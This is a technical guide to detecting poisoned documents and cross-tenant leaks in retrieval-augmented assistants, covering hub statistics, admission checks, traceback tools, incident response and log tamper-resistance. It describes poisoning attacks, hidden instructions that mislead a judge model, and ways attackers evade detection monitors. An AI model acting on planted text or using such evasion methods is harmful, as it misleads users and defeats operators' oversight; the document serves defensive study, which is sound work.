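MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median of the counts' distances from their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution.

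With a median of 3 and a MAD of 2, the denominator is about 2.97. A chunk with 600 appearances scores 597/2.97, or about 201, and stands out, while one with 5 appearances scores an unremarkable 0.7.

The mean and standard deviation work badly here because the hubs inflate them. Suppose 990 chunks appear about three times each and ten planted chunks appear 600 times each. The mean rises to 9 and the standard deviation to 59. A smaller hub with 100 appearances would be only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the operator would probably ignore it, although its score based on the median and MAD is about 33.

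The formula fails when more than half of the chunks don't appear during the week, because the median and MAD are then both zero. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, avoid dividing by zero by keeping the denominator at or above the equivalent of one appearance. But in a large store's log, a chunk that appeared just six times would then score 6, and Habler and colleagues treat scores above 5 as potential threats. The operator can reduce this problem by comparing only chunks that appeared at least once.

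A high count can also mean that a chunk is popular. In the week after Christmas, the shop's genuine returns policy might appear 600 times because 600 people asked about returns. Habler and colleagues therefore sort the queries into $n$ topics and measure how evenly a document's appearances are spread among them:

$$s = -\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j \ln p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the appearances that fall in topic $j$. The result is 1 if a document appears equally often in every topic and 0 if it appears in only one. With 20 topics, a returns page with 90% of its appearances in one topic and the rest spread evenly would have a value of 0.21. In the researchers' tests, hubs aimed at all queries had a value of 0.92.

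Their detector, which they released as open-source software in February 2026, combines these two measures with several others. One checks whether a document keeps its high rank when the queries change slightly, and another looks for near-identical copies. The detector doesn't need a retrieval log, because it sends its own sample of queries to the store, but it can also use real queries. Its accuracy depends on how closely the sample resembles what people ask, so a log that contains the query text can supply a better sample than the software can generate.

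Habler and colleagues planted ten hubs in each of two image collections with about 5,000 items. The detector's ten highest-scoring items included nine of the hubs, and its top twenty included all ten. In a collection of about 5,000 financial texts with five planted hubs, the hubs had the five highest scores. The detector found one or two more hubs out of ten when it measured how appearances were spread across topics than when it only counted them.

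They then ran the detector on a million web passages that contained no planted hubs. Every passage it listed for review scored below 10, whereas the hubs in the earlier tests scored 13 to 17. An operator could therefore investigate only passages that score above 10. Without that threshold, even reviewing the top 0.1% would mean reading 1,000 passages. But the earlier tests used small collections, and a planted hub might not stand out as clearly among a million passages.

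### Checking documents before anyone can retrieve them

If a periodic scan runs every Sunday, a hub planted on Monday can reach users for six days before the next scan. In June 2026, Pathak and Sharma proposed closing this gap by testing each document before adding it to the index.

Their method uses a fixed set of 5,571 sample queries, which they call sentinels. For each sentinel, the software stores the similarity score of the tenth-ranked document. A new document with a higher score would enter that sentinel's top ten. The software counts the sentinels for which this would happen and quarantines the document if their share is too large. In their main test, with 100,000 documents, the limit was about 0.07% of sentinels, or roughly four.

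The check quarantined every hub aimed at all topics. Across five runs, it caught an average of 91% of hubs made of actual words, which are harder to build, and 79% in the worst run. It wrongly quarantined 1.2% of random documents and 1.1% of general overviews and definitions. The calculations added about 3% to indexing time.

The check was much less accurate with natural hubs, which are harmless documents that many queries retrieve, and flagged 86% of them. In a company's store, some of these will be the pages that staff use most. Pathak and Sharma conclude that the count can't separate natural hubs from planted ones and that somebody has to check where each hub came from. The source, uploader and approval records are useful for this.

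### Whether each topic needs its own threshold

The two studies disagree about looking for hubs within individual topics. Habler and colleagues tested a scan on a collection containing ten planted items that each dominated a single topic and fifteen harmless items that appeared across all topics. When a reviewer could look at only ten items, the scan selected only harmless ones. After the researchers limited the sample queries to the attacked topic, it found all ten planted items.

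Pathak and Sharma compared a single threshold for the whole store with separate thresholds for each of 500 topics. In their main comparison, the separate thresholds caught no additional attacks with any of five embedding models. For hubs made of actual words, the separate thresholds caught 85%, while the single threshold caught 91%. They attribute this to embedding models placing most texts in a fairly narrow range of directions. A document that moves closer to many questions on one topic therefore also moves closer to questions on other topics, which raises the overall count.

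They also ran Habler and colleagues' detector on their own store. It caught every hub with or without the topic setting, so the setting could not improve the result. They think the findings disagree because topic scans have an advantage only when a topic is isolated from the rest of the store. They found one isolated topic, a small set of queries about COVID-19 research, where a hub could dominate the topic without standing out overall. Separate thresholds did not help there, because genuine documents in that field also appear together so often.

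The studies probably disagree partly because they measure success differently. In Habler and colleagues' test, the overall score separated the planted items from the rest almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.995, but the scan failed because fifteen harmless items competed for ten places on the reviewer's list. Pathak and Sharma used a threshold, which any number of documents can exceed. Before setting up hundreds of separate thresholds, an operator with a short review list could try excluding the hubs that staff have already found harmless, again by content hash.

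An assistant that serves many tenants needs separate counts. The permission filter allows shop_0412's pages to appear only in shop_0412's searches. If that shop asks 50 questions a week, a page retrieved for every question appears 50 times, which may be less often than an ordinary page at a busy shop. The operator should divide each page's appearances by the number of questions from the tenants that can retrieve it, then compare that rate with the rates for other pages available to the same tenants. At the smallest shops, with a few dozen pages and questions, no statistic will be reliable.

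### Chunks that appear only for sensitive questions

Many attackers want the opposite of a hub, a document that appears for a few valuable questions and stays out of sight otherwise. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested a measure for this pattern. The operator first marks certain questions as sensitive, for example those about refunds or passwords. The score for a document $d$ is the sensitive share of its retrievals:

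$$\mathrm{QPD}(d) = \frac{f_{\text{sensitive}}(d)}{f_{\text{sensitive}}(d)+f_{\text{benign}}(d)},$$

where each $f$ is how often that kind of question retrieves the document. A score near 1 means that almost only sensitive questions retrieve it.

At a setting that wrongly flagged one harmless document in 10,000, the measure caught two-thirds of the planted documents among Wikipedia articles but only one-sixth among posts from a security forum. A likely reason is that genuine posts about passwords also appear mainly for questions about passwords, just as the shop's real refund policy would appear mainly for questions about refunds. Each collection had only nine attacks, and Thornton describes the detection results as exploratory.

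Thornton estimates that this setting would produce fewer than ten alerts a day. The figures, 6.8 and 9.7, match the number of documents in each collection divided by 10,000, so Thornton assumes that the software scores every document once a day. By the same calculation, a store with a million chunks would produce about 100 alerts a day. Many would be for the same documents as the day before, and the operator could suppress those repeats after one review.

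Another sign in Thornton's list is a document that suddenly becomes popular after months without being retrieved. The study does not test this sign because doing so would require a long record from a working system. An operator with a year of logs could measure how often this happens without an attack, for instance when people need tax forms each spring.

### Groups of planted documents

Attackers can avoid creating a hub by spreading the attack over several documents. In August 2026, Pathak and Sharma showed in *Coverage Is Not Containment* that their own admission check fails against such a group. Ten documents, each unremarkable, filled all ten retrieval slots for one chosen question, and the model then gave the attacker's answer for 88% of the questions tested.

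The researchers trained a classifier on every document feature they could measure at admission. It caught 4.2% of the attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of legitimate uploads. A planted group of documents is hard to detect because it looks the same as a genuine upload on a narrow subject. When the shop adds ten pages about a new laptop model, those pages also resemble one another and cover a subject that was missing before.

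The missing evidence appears later in the retrieval log. Customers will ask many different questions about the new laptop that retrieve the genuine pages, while the planted pages appear almost only for the attacker's chosen question. Pathak and Sharma built a monitor that combines how recently the top results entered the store with how few different queries retrieve them. In a test on 300 attacks and 300 legitimate uploads, it caught every attack with a false alarm rate of 1%.

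This is the best result for a log-based signal against targeted poisoning, but the test conditions favoured the monitor. The legitimate uploads attracted many questions, while a genuine page at a small shop might get only one in its first week. Detection also takes time because it depends on whether other people ask about the subject, and the first user may have a wrong answer by then. Pathak and Sharma write that an attacker could evade the monitor by targeting a popular question, adding the documents slowly so that they no longer count as recent, or sending fake queries to make the documents appear in demand.

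Groups of planted documents can also stand out within a single set of results. *GuardRAG* (2026) examined 900 cases from three attacks and three datasets. In 896, the planted documents were closer to one another than to the legitimate ones, and in 862 a clustering method put all the planted documents in one group. To see this pattern, the operator needs the chunks' vectors or their text, which can be found in the archive using the log's hashes. The pattern can't appear if the search returns only one planted document.

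An attack from October 2026 shows how quickly these signals weaken. Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Poisoning the Neighborhood*, planted 40 or 60 documents in a store of two million Wikipedia documents to promote one product or idea across a whole topic. The planted documents reached the top five for more than 70% of the questions they tested on the topic, none of which the researchers had used to build the attack. They then tried existing defences:

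| Defence | Planted documents it caught | Harmless documents it also removed or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Two hub measures | None | Just under 1% |
| Clustering filter, one planted document in the top five | 21–24% | 60–63% |
| Clustering filter, nothing planted in the top five | None to catch | 79% |
| Perplexity filter, set to remove half the planted documents | 50% | About 26%, or 512,000 documents |

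The hub measures failed because each planted document covered only part of the topic, so none appeared unusually often across the whole store. A lower threshold would not have helped much, since the researchers tried several and the result stayed at zero.

The clustering filter, RAGDefender, did worse than removing documents at random. In a set of five results with one planted document, it removed on average about 2.5 of the four harmless documents, but removed the planted one only about 20% of the time, a ratio of ten to twelve harmless documents for every planted one. The filter works by detecting groups, and a single planted document among four others doesn't form one. These figures are therefore compatible with those in *GuardRAG*, which describe results with a different number of planted documents.

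An operator might still find such an attack by adding up appearances across documents. If the 40 pages came from one account in the same week, the account's total for that topic would be high even though no single page stood out. An attacker can counter this by using many accounts and spreading the uploads over months. The pages would then share only the product they recommend, and a reviewer would have to read the documents behind the topic's answers to notice it.

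### One document for one question

The hardest case is a single false page aimed at a question that people actually ask. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted one document per question and got the attacker's answer in 61% to 91% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. The planted documents had little competition because the stores were very small, with fewer than 130 genuine passages for one dataset and about 9,100 for the largest. They did not test any defences. The result shows that a well-written false page can lead a model to give the attacker's answer once the search returns it, but not how often that would happen in a large store.

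Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, used a more realistic system in which a reranker chose five passages from 100 candidates. They had trained the reranker only on harmless text, yet it stopped most older attacks. It cut the success rate of one version of CorruptRAG from 86% to 3%. They then designed an attack with the reranker in mind. With one planted document per question, this attack succeeded in 58.6% of cases on Natural Questions and 31.6% on MS MARCO, a set of questions from a web search engine. Perplexity did not help detect an earlier version of these texts, because too many harmless passages had similar values.

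A person reading the page may not recognise it as poisoned either. In a test for *SilentRetrieval* (2026), ten people with research experience in language processing rated 600 documents. They marked 57% of PoisonedRAG's texts as suspicious, but only 15% of the texts from a newer attack designed to read naturally. A reviewer who opens an alert, finds a fluent page and closes the case could therefore be wrong most of the time. To be sure, the reviewer has to compare the page's claim with an independent record or ask the person responsible for the subject.

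The ninety-day page would pass nearly all the tests in this section. If five clerks a week ask about laptop returns, its hub score is 0.7, given a median of 3 and a MAD of 2. It appears only for questions about returns, and different clerks word those questions differently, so the demand for it looks genuine. There are no other poisoned pages for a clustering method to group with it. The remaining clues are that u_60077 doesn't normally write policies and that the page displaced an older one. Both disappear if the attacker uses the policy manager's account to edit the existing page.

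Retrieval statistics are mainly useful for detecting broad or conspicuous poisoning, such as one document that is retrieved for hundreds of unrelated questions, or ten new documents that suddenly fill the results for a rarely asked question. They will usually miss a single plausible poisoned document that answers one ordinary question. An operator has a better chance of stopping that document by requiring a named person to approve each new or changed policy document, and by comparing the content hashes in the log with those of the approved versions.

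## What can be done once an alert fires?

Responding to an alert involves preserving the log entries, confirming the fault, containing it, measuring its reach, repairing the damage and notifying the people affected. Preservation always comes first, but whether to confirm or contain the fault next depends on the alert. If a chunk from shop_0377 reaches a clerk at shop_0412, the operator should contain the leak before working out its cause, because the next search may expose another document. But somebody should check that a new returns page is false before removing staff access to it if the page only looks suspicious.

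### The order of work

Containment can destroy evidence. If an administrator deletes the ninety-day page, the next synchronisation may remove its chunks from the index, along with the records of who uploaded it and when it was ingested. The operator should therefore first copy the log entries, the chunk's text, the current access rules and the source system's version history to storage exempt from routine deletion.

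| Alert | How to confirm it | First containment |
|---|---|---|
| Another tenant's chunk in a prompt | Check the sharing agreements and the independent ownership register | Withhold that owner's chunks from the receiving tenant |
| Canary code in the wrong tenant's prompt | The code is already proof | The same, or switch off retrieval if the cause is unknown |
| Hidden instruction | Read the chunk, and check which tools the assistant used afterward | Keep the chunk out of prompts until someone has read it |
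| Read of a restricted file | Check that the policy covered the file, user and application that day | Block the assistant from files with that label |
| New source, hub or other sign of poisoning | Ask the person responsible for the subject | Usually none until that person has answered |

Containment can apply to a chunk, a source or a whole tenant. Quarantining a chunk keeps it in storage but stops the search from returning it, which is enough if one contract has the wrong owner label. If a connector has the wrong customer number, the next synchronisation will bring in more mislabelled contracts, so the operator has to block the connector. If a software update has removed the permission filter, any chunk could leak, so the operator has to switch off retrieval for every tenant. Switching it off for shop_0412 alone would stop its clerks from seeing other shops' documents, but other shops could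 still see shop_0412's.

While retrieval is off, the assistant should tell users that it can't look up documents. Otherwise the model may guess an answer, such as a return period, from its training data. Quarantining a chunk in the index doesn't remove its text from cached answers, open conversations or memory notes, so the operator also has to clear any that contain it.

### When quarantine can be automatic

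Automatic quarantine suits a confirmed ownership violation because the test is exact and the response can be narrow. Software can look up the chunk's source in the ownership register, find that it belongs to shop_0377, and withhold it from shop_0412 within seconds, while staff at shop_0377 can still use it. If the two shops have an unrecorded sharing agreement, the clerks at shop_0412 lose access to one document for about an hour.

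A weak sign of poisoning is a poor basis for the same response, partly because false flags can outnumber real ones by more than fifty to one. An attacker can also cause false alarms deliberately. Someone with a login at the shop could send several hundred questions on different subjects, all mentioning laptop returns, until the genuine returns policy looks like a hub. If the software then removed that policy, the planted page would have no genuine policy to compete with.

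Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, warn of a similar attack through user complaints. The attacker reports correct answers as wrong so that the operator's software traces the supposed errors to true documents and removes them. The researchers recommend that a person verify the findings.

Some automatic responses are less risky. The software can keep serving the last approved version of a policy while someone reviews the new one, so the shop loses only the latest change during the review. It can also leave a chunk flagged for hidden instructions out of a single prompt without removing it from the store. Any automatic quarantine should expire after a day or so unless a person confirms it, so that a true document doesn't stay hidden because nobody read the alert.

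### Two queries for measuring reach

To measure reach, the operator needs a list of every answer that a chunk could have influenced. The first query below produces this list, assuming the operator saves each answer with its request and session IDs in a table called `answers`.

```sql
SELECT a.request, a.tenant, a.user, a.time, a.answer
FROM answers AS a
WHERE EXISTS (
  SELECT 1 FROM log_chunks AS c
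  WHERE c.session = a.session
    AND c.time   <= a.time
    AND c.in_prompt
    AND c.sha256  = :hash);
```

The second query works in the other direction, from a bad answer to every chunk that could have contributed to it:

```sql
SELECT c.time, c.rank, c.doc, c.sha256, c.source, c.uploader
FROM log_chunks AS c
JOIN answers AS a ON a.session = c.session
WHERE a.request = :request
  AND c.time   <= a.time
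  AND c.in_prompt
ORDER BY c.time, c.rank;
```

Both match on the session because a chunk fetched for one question can stay in the conversation for the next. They return slightly too much if the assistant had already dropped the chunk from a long conversation.

Suppose a manager at the shop notices the ninety-day page on December 19, three weeks after u_60077 added it. The operator runs the first query with the page's hash, and somebody reads the results:

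| What the operator counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Answers whose own search put the page in the prompt | 15 |
| Later answers in the same conversations | 6 |
| Answers to read | 21 |
| Answers that gave ninety days | 11 |
| Clerks who received at least one of them | 9 |

Two of the eleven wrong answers were replies to follow-up questions, so a query that matched only on the request would have missed them. The other ten answers either gave thirty days or concerned something else.

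Suppose the investigation begins instead with the answer at 14:07 on December 1. The second query returns ten chunks, two of which give a return period for laptops, one of thirty days and the other of ninety. The ninety-day chunk is from a page added by u_60077, who added four other pages that month. The operator runs the first query on each of those pages and finds that three never reached a prompt. The fourth, about refunds without a receipt, was in the prompt for six more answers. Someone needs to read those answers.

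For a leak, the operator should also run the ownership check on older log entries. Data may have leaked before the first alert, particularly if the operator started the check recently. The earliest violation gives a better estimate of when the exposure began.

### Microsoft's playbook for Copilot

Microsoft's June 2026 playbook, which covers Copilot and Azure AI services, sets out an investigation order called the scope–context–signal sequence. Investigators first identify the user, time and service, then the resources accessed, and only then examine the detector's alert.

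The playbook's version of the reach query starts with the CopilotActivity table. According to TechInformed, investigators use it to build a timeline of a user's activity and to list the files, emails and calendar items involved, which show the incident's "blast radius". They then compare unusual access with the company's data classification. To find everyone who may have received a false statement from a planted file, an analyst can search the same records for the file's ID. But the records don't include the file's version, so the analyst has to compare access times with the file's edit history.

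Investigators also need access to the separate Microsoft Purview tools that hold the prompts and responses, and a customer should arrange that access before an incident. According to Microsoft, even the audit records reach a Microsoft Defender table only if the customer has enabled a connector.

Power users and automation can also exceed the playbook's threshold of 50 Copilot events per user in an hour, since one event a minute is enough. Comparing the count with the user's own history is therefore more informative than the count alone. The threshold could help find a stolen login that somebody is using to copy documents, but it doesn't help find a planted file, which can mislead a user in a single event.

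For Azure AI, the playbook has investigators look for related events within one hour. If a model's response exposed a credential and someone then listed the service's access keys, the two events may belong to one intrusion. The customer has to replace the exposed credential even if no such activity follows. The playbook also includes a query for agents that people can use without logging in, since an investigator may be unable to link those agents' actions to a person.

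### Tracing a wrong answer through the store

A person can read the ten chunks behind one answer. That may not be enough if an attacker planted many texts, because others may rank just below the top ten and move up when the operator removes the first group. Traceback software also searches for these lower-ranked texts.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe a system called RAGForensics. It starts from a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported:

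1. The system fetches the top five texts for the question.
2. A language model reads each text and judges whether it tries to induce the reported answer. The prompt tells the model to ignore whether the answer is true.
3. The system sets aside every text that the model blames and searches again without them.
4. It repeats these steps until the top five contain no blamed texts.

The researchers tested RAGForensics on three question sets (Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO) and three attacks, with 50 wrong answers for each combination. It missed between 0% and 3.2% of the planted texts and misidentified between 0.4% and 2.7% of the harmless ones as planted. These error rates matter less than they would in a scan of every retrieval, because the system examines only a few texts after each complaint. If it checks five harmless texts per complaint, a 2.7% rate would misidentify about one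 text for every seven complaints.

RAGForensics finds the texts that support an answer, whether or not anyone planted them, because its model does not assess whether texts are true. It would flag a forged ninety-day policy and a genuine but outdated one alike. If a user falsely reported "thirty days" as wrong, it would flag the true policy.

The same research group later found a larger weakness. In four attacks that make an assistant refuse to answer, RAGForensics missed 54% to 87% of the planted texts on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The group thinks that instructions in those texts misled the model acting as judge. Its newer system, RAGOrigin, relies on scores instead:

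1. The system ranks the store by similarity to the question and divides the ranking into groups of five. It has the assistant's model answer the question from each group in turn, and stops once only half of the groups tested have produced the wrong answer. This usually leaves a few dozen texts.
2. It gives each of those texts three scores. The first is the text's similarity to the question. For the other two, a small language model reads the text, and the system measures how well the model can then predict the question and the wrong answer.
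3. It puts the scores on a common scale, averages them, and uses a clustering method to divide the texts into two groups. It blames the group with the higher average.

For a text $u$, the combined score is

$$\mathrm{RS}(u)=\frac{\overline{\mathrm{ES}}(u)+\overline{\mathrm{SC}}(u)+\overline{\mathrm{GC}}(u)}{3},$$

where ES is the similarity score, SC is the score for predicting the question, GC is the score for predicting the wrong answer, and the bars mean that each score is on the common scale.

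Across five datasets and nine attacks, RAGOrigin missed no more than 1% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged no more than 3% of the harmless ones. After the researchers removed the texts it flagged, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. Tracing one wrong answer took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors and cost at most $0.0004 in model fees.

Searching below the top five texts was important. When Zhang and colleagues limited RAGOrigin to those five, it missed 48% of the planted texts in one version of the PoisonedRAG attack and 80% in another attack, Phantom. This is probably because planted texts often filled all five places, so dividing them into two groups cleared some of them.

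Because the system divides the texts into two groups, it will also normally flag at least one as poisoned, even if nobody planted anything. The researchers therefore suggest first asking the model the question without any documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, the error probably came from its training. This check identified 97% of the wrong answers that occurred without an attack. It wouldn't rule out poisoning when the cause is a genuine but outdated returns policy, because the model would be unlikely to give the shop's old return period without the document.

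The default tests of both systems used five planted texts per question, so the results provide little evidence of how either would handle a single page such as the ninety-day policy. In that case, a person reading the ten chunks may be quicker.

### Finding the false words inside a chunk

Quarantining a whole chunk can remove useful text. If an attacker changed one number in the genuine returns policy, the same chunk might still contain the correct rules on packaging and receipts. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes RAGCharacter, a system that looks for the responsible words.

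RAGCharacter saves the full prompt with every answer, including the position of each chunk. After an alert, the system hides part of the saved prompt and runs the model again to see whether the wrong answer disappears. It first hides the words of the wrong answer in the highest-ranked chunk that contains them. If the wrong answer persists, it tries hiding up to five chunks, then up to five sentences in the most influential chunk, then up to twelve shorter phrases. Finally, it shortens the best phrase by repeated halving. The process may need anywhere from one extra call to the model in a simple case to several dozen in a difficult one.

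Cui and Liu tested RAGCharacter with five attacks and six models. On Natural Questions, between 0.3% and 13% of the characters it marked were not part of the planted text. On MS MARCO, where the documents were more varied, the range was 0% to 23%. RAGForensics and RAGOrigin did far worse on this measure, mainly because they mark whole chunks. Versions that the researchers adapted to mark shorter passages still did worse than RAGCharacter.

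The test counted only wrong answers that matched a planted answer, and the method partly depends on finding that answer's wording in a chunk. A false page that leads the model to a conclusion without stating it would be harder to trace. The result also applies only to the saved prompt, because a new search may fetch different chunks after someone corrects the wording.

TRACE, the June 2026 method that follows influential words, can run before the assistant answers and needs no complaint. It measures how strongly each word in a retrieved document affects the model's tendency to write a fixed phrase, "Yes, the answer is:". If $x_i$ is the vector for one word or part of a word, $x_{1:n}$ is the whole input and $y$ is the phrase, then

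$$\mathrm{Influence}(x_i)=\left\lVert \nabla_{x_i}\log P_\theta(y\mid x_{1:n})\right\rVert_2,$$

which is large when a small change in the vector would greatly change the probability of the phrase. At its balanced setting, TRACE keeps phrases that are influential in at least four of the five documents. It then repeats the measurement with each of those phrases in place of $y$ and raises an alert if the same influential words recur in at least three documents.

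At this setting, TRACE detected 88% of poisoned result sets on average across three models and raised false alarms on 13% of clean ones. A stricter setting reduced false alarms to about 8%. At a more sensitive setting, TRACE took about one second per question with two of the models and nine seconds with the third, compared with 5 to 17 seconds for RAGForensics. When Chen and colleagues tested 17 questions with at least three genuine passages supporting the correct answer, the false alarm rate rose to 39%. A shop with several pages that all give thirty days could therefore cause many alerts. A single planted page would probably cause none, because its words wouldn't recur.

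### What the log can supply

A retrieval log can replace some of the searches that these methods need:

| Method | What stored records can supply | What has to run again |
|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | The question, the wrong answer and the first set of chunks | Searches after each removal, and the model that judges each text |
| RAGOrigin | The same, plus any lower-ranked candidates in the log | The ranking below those candidates, test answers and scoring |
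| RAGCharacter | The complete prompt and answer | Only the assistant's model |
| TRACE | The question and the text of the chunks | The influence calculation, on a model whose internal values are available |

The example log entry contains hashes instead of the full prompt, so to use RAGCharacter, the operator would have to rebuild the prompt from the archived chunks, the conversation and the instructions that version 5.1 of the assistant used. The operator should save those instructions whenever they change.

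Archived chunks matter most when the document store has changed since the bad answer. If someone has already corrected an altered policy, a new search will find only the correct text. Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin on a changed store, but they had only added ten relevant texts per question, and the planted texts were still there. To trace a text that has since disappeared, the operator has to run the first round on the archived chunks. Later rounds need a saved copy of the index from the day of the bad answer, or they will search a different set of documents.

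### Repair and notification

Engineers repair a leak by correcting the access rule, owner label or session code, then repeating the canary probe that should have failed. They should also run the ownership check on all log entries made since the correction. The operator repairs a poisoned store by removing every copy of the planted text, restoring the approved version and rebuilding the affected chunks.

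The operator should then ask the original question again. If the same wrong answer comes back, Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the model rather than an attack. However, a planted text that the traceback missed could also cause it. They suggest adding a correct text written to rank highly for that question. At the shop, this could be a short approved page giving the return period for laptops.

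The nine clerks who received the ninety-day answer need the correct one, and the shop has to decide whether to honour any promises they made to customers. After a leak, the software firm should tell shop_0377 which documents leaked, when, who could have seen them, and whether any answer repeated their contents. If the documents contained personal data, the shop may have its own legal deadline. EU law generally gives a company 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to report it to the regulator, so the software firm should send the confirmed facts immediately and add the final counts later.

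## Can the log be trusted, and how long may it be kept?

The search for answers influenced by the ninety-day page returned 21 results. That number is right only if the software logged every retrieval and nobody deleted any entries afterward.

### When a quiet log is a broken one

In August 2025 Microsoft fixed a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot that had let people read files without a matching entry in the audit log, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*. Microsoft reportedly rated the fault "important" but didn't notify customers. Organisations therefore didn't know that their logs were incomplete, as the summary in OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* notes. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) locates the gap in the payload of the audit events, the part that holds the details, so a customer who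 only counted Copilot events could have missed it.

Most checks on a retrieval log pass when they find no entries that indicate a problem. The ownership check, for example, finds no violations when the system has stopped logging, just as it would if the system were working perfectly. An operator therefore needs separate tests of the log itself.

One way to test the log is to schedule a retrieval with a known result. A test account asks a question that a particular page answers best, and a program checks that an entry with the right document and content hash appears within a few minutes. A missing entry proves a fault, whereas a canary document proves one when its entry appears in the wrong place. Like the canary probes, the test should cover every route to the data, because different code often writes the entries for each route. Copilot customers can also run this test by storing a harmless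 file, asking Copilot about it every day, and looking for the file's name in AccessedResources.

Scheduled retrievals quickly reveal a log that has stopped, but they are slow to reveal one that loses a few entries. If the software loses a share $f$ of entries at random, the chance that $n$ test retrievals all appear in the log is

$$(1-f)^n.$$

Testing every 15 minutes gives 96 tests a day. If the software loses 1% of log entries, the operator has a 95% chance of noticing within about three days. If it loses 0.1%, reaching the same chance takes a month, and by then the log of an assistant that handles 100,000 requests a day will be missing about 3,000 entries.

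Reconciliation finds small losses sooner. The document store can keep its own record of the searches it served, and a program can compare that record with the retrieval log every hour. It should match individual searches instead of totals, since fifty missing entries and fifty duplicates would cancel out. The query below also compares the number of chunks, so that it finds entries with an incomplete list:

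```sql
SELECT s.request, s.search, s.returned, COUNT(c.chunk) AS logged
FROM store_searches AS s
LEFT JOIN log_chunks AS c
  ON c.request = s.request
 AND c.search  = s.search
GROUP BY s.request, s.search, s.returned
HAVING COUNT(c.chunk) <> s.returned;
```

If an operator logs low-ranked candidates for only a sample of requests, it should run this query on that sample. For the other requests, it can look for searches that returned chunks but have no chunks in the log.

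Some mismatches have harmless causes, such as maintenance jobs that search the store directly. Others show that a program is bypassing the API that writes the log, which the operator needs to know even if no data leaked. Reconciliation can't find text that reached the model without a search of the store, such as a web page or a document the user had open. It also fails if the same code writes both records, because one bug can then drop the same entry from both.

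The operator also has to decide what the assistant does when the log is unavailable. If it keeps answering, an attacker who can overload the logging service can work without leaving a record, but if it stops, a full disk takes the support desk offline. One compromise is to hold entries in a temporary queue and, once the queue is full, refuse searches of restricted sources while continuing to answer from public ones.

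### Protecting entries from tampering

An intruder who plants a document has a reason to edit the log afterward, and so does an administrator who caused a leak. Append-only storage accepts new entries but prevents ordinary administrators from changing or deleting existing ones until a set date. In some products, however, a more powerful administrator can shorten that period or close the whole storage account, so the operator should check who has those rights.

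A hash chain makes changes visible instead of preventing them. The software computes a hash for each entry from the entry's text and the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i),$$

where $e_i$ is the entry, $H$ is the hash function and the two bars mean that the software joins the two pieces of text. A real system would use a function such as SHA-256, but a toy version is easier to follow. Suppose each entry contains only a document number. To get the next value, the software multiplies the previous value by 31, adds the document number, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. The chain starts at zero, and the second entry records the ninety-day page, number 88172.

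| Entry | Document in the true log | Chain value | Document after tampering | Recomputed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40215 | 335 | 40215 | 335 |
| 2 | 88172 | 851 | 40215 | 750 |
| 3 | 40377 | 956 | 40377 | 816 |

The intruder has replaced the ninety-day page with an ordinary document. When an auditor recomputes the chain, the second value is 750 instead of 851, and the third value doesn't match either, even though its entry is unchanged. Deleting the second entry would also change the final value, from 956 to 912. With only 997 possible values, an intruder could easily find another document number that gives 851. SHA-256 has about $10^{77}$ possible values, too many for such a search to be feasible.

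But an intruder who can edit the entries can probably also edit the stored chain values, recomputing them all from the second entry onward so that the new chain is consistent. Someone could also cut off the last hundred entries, and the shorter chain would still pass every test. To detect either, the operator has to send the latest value and the number of entries somewhere the intruder can't reach, for example to an outside auditor every hour. Entries from the hour before the break-in remain exposed until the next value is sent.

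With separate administrators, the people who run the assistant and its document store can't delete log entries, and the people who run the log can't alter documents. One stolen login is therefore not enough to plant a page and erase the evidence. The separation fails if the two groups cooperate, or if a third administrator controls the login system and can assign either role to anyone. In a small firm with a single engineer, sending the chain values to an outsider is probably more realistic.

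None of these measures helps with an entry that was false or missing from the start. For example, if a coding error records the clerk under the wrong tenant, append-only storage will preserve that error.

### What the log gives away

The questions people ask an assistant can be more revealing than the documents it searches. A manager who asks how much notice to give an employee on sick leave has disclosed a plan that may not be in any file. The retrieved chunks add extracts from contracts, salary records and complaints. Permission rules keep these documents apart in the store, but a full-text log puts the extracts in one place, where an engineer with access to the log can read parts of documents they can't open directly. Logged chunks can also contain hidden instructions, which could affect a language model that staff use to search the log.

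A log that several tenants share can itself leak. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture*, a study from January 2026, measured this with a tenant logging leakage rate:

$$\mathrm{TLLR} = \frac{\text{leaked log entries visible to a tenant}}{\text{all log entries visible to that tenant}}.$$

The researchers simulated a company whose personnel, finance and research departments were separate tenants, each with its own model and confidential documents. None of their attack prompts got another department's data out of a model, but 2 of the 20 visible log entries (10%) leaked data. With so few entries, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 32%, so the test gives little indication of how often real logs leak. It does show that separating the models and document stores isn't enough if their logs go into a shared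 system. Before giving a shop access to its own log entries, the software firm should test the log for cross-tenant access in the same way as the documents.

The study's main proposal is to destroy conversation data, including the session's logs and metadata, as soon as the session ends. That protects the clerk's questions from later intruders, but it would also remove the evidence that the ninety-day page reached nine clerks. A less drastic approach is to delete the text and keep the rest:

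| What the operator keeps | Checks that still work | Checks that the operator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full text of queries and chunks | All of them | None |
| IDs and hashes only | Ownership, new sources, existing flags and the list of exposed users | Telling a hub from a popular page, finding similar queries from colluding accounts, scanning old chunks with a new detector, and reading a chunk that somebody has since changed |
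| Text for 30 days, IDs and hashes for a year | All of them for 30 days, then only those that use IDs and hashes | Text-based checks on anything discovered after 30 days |

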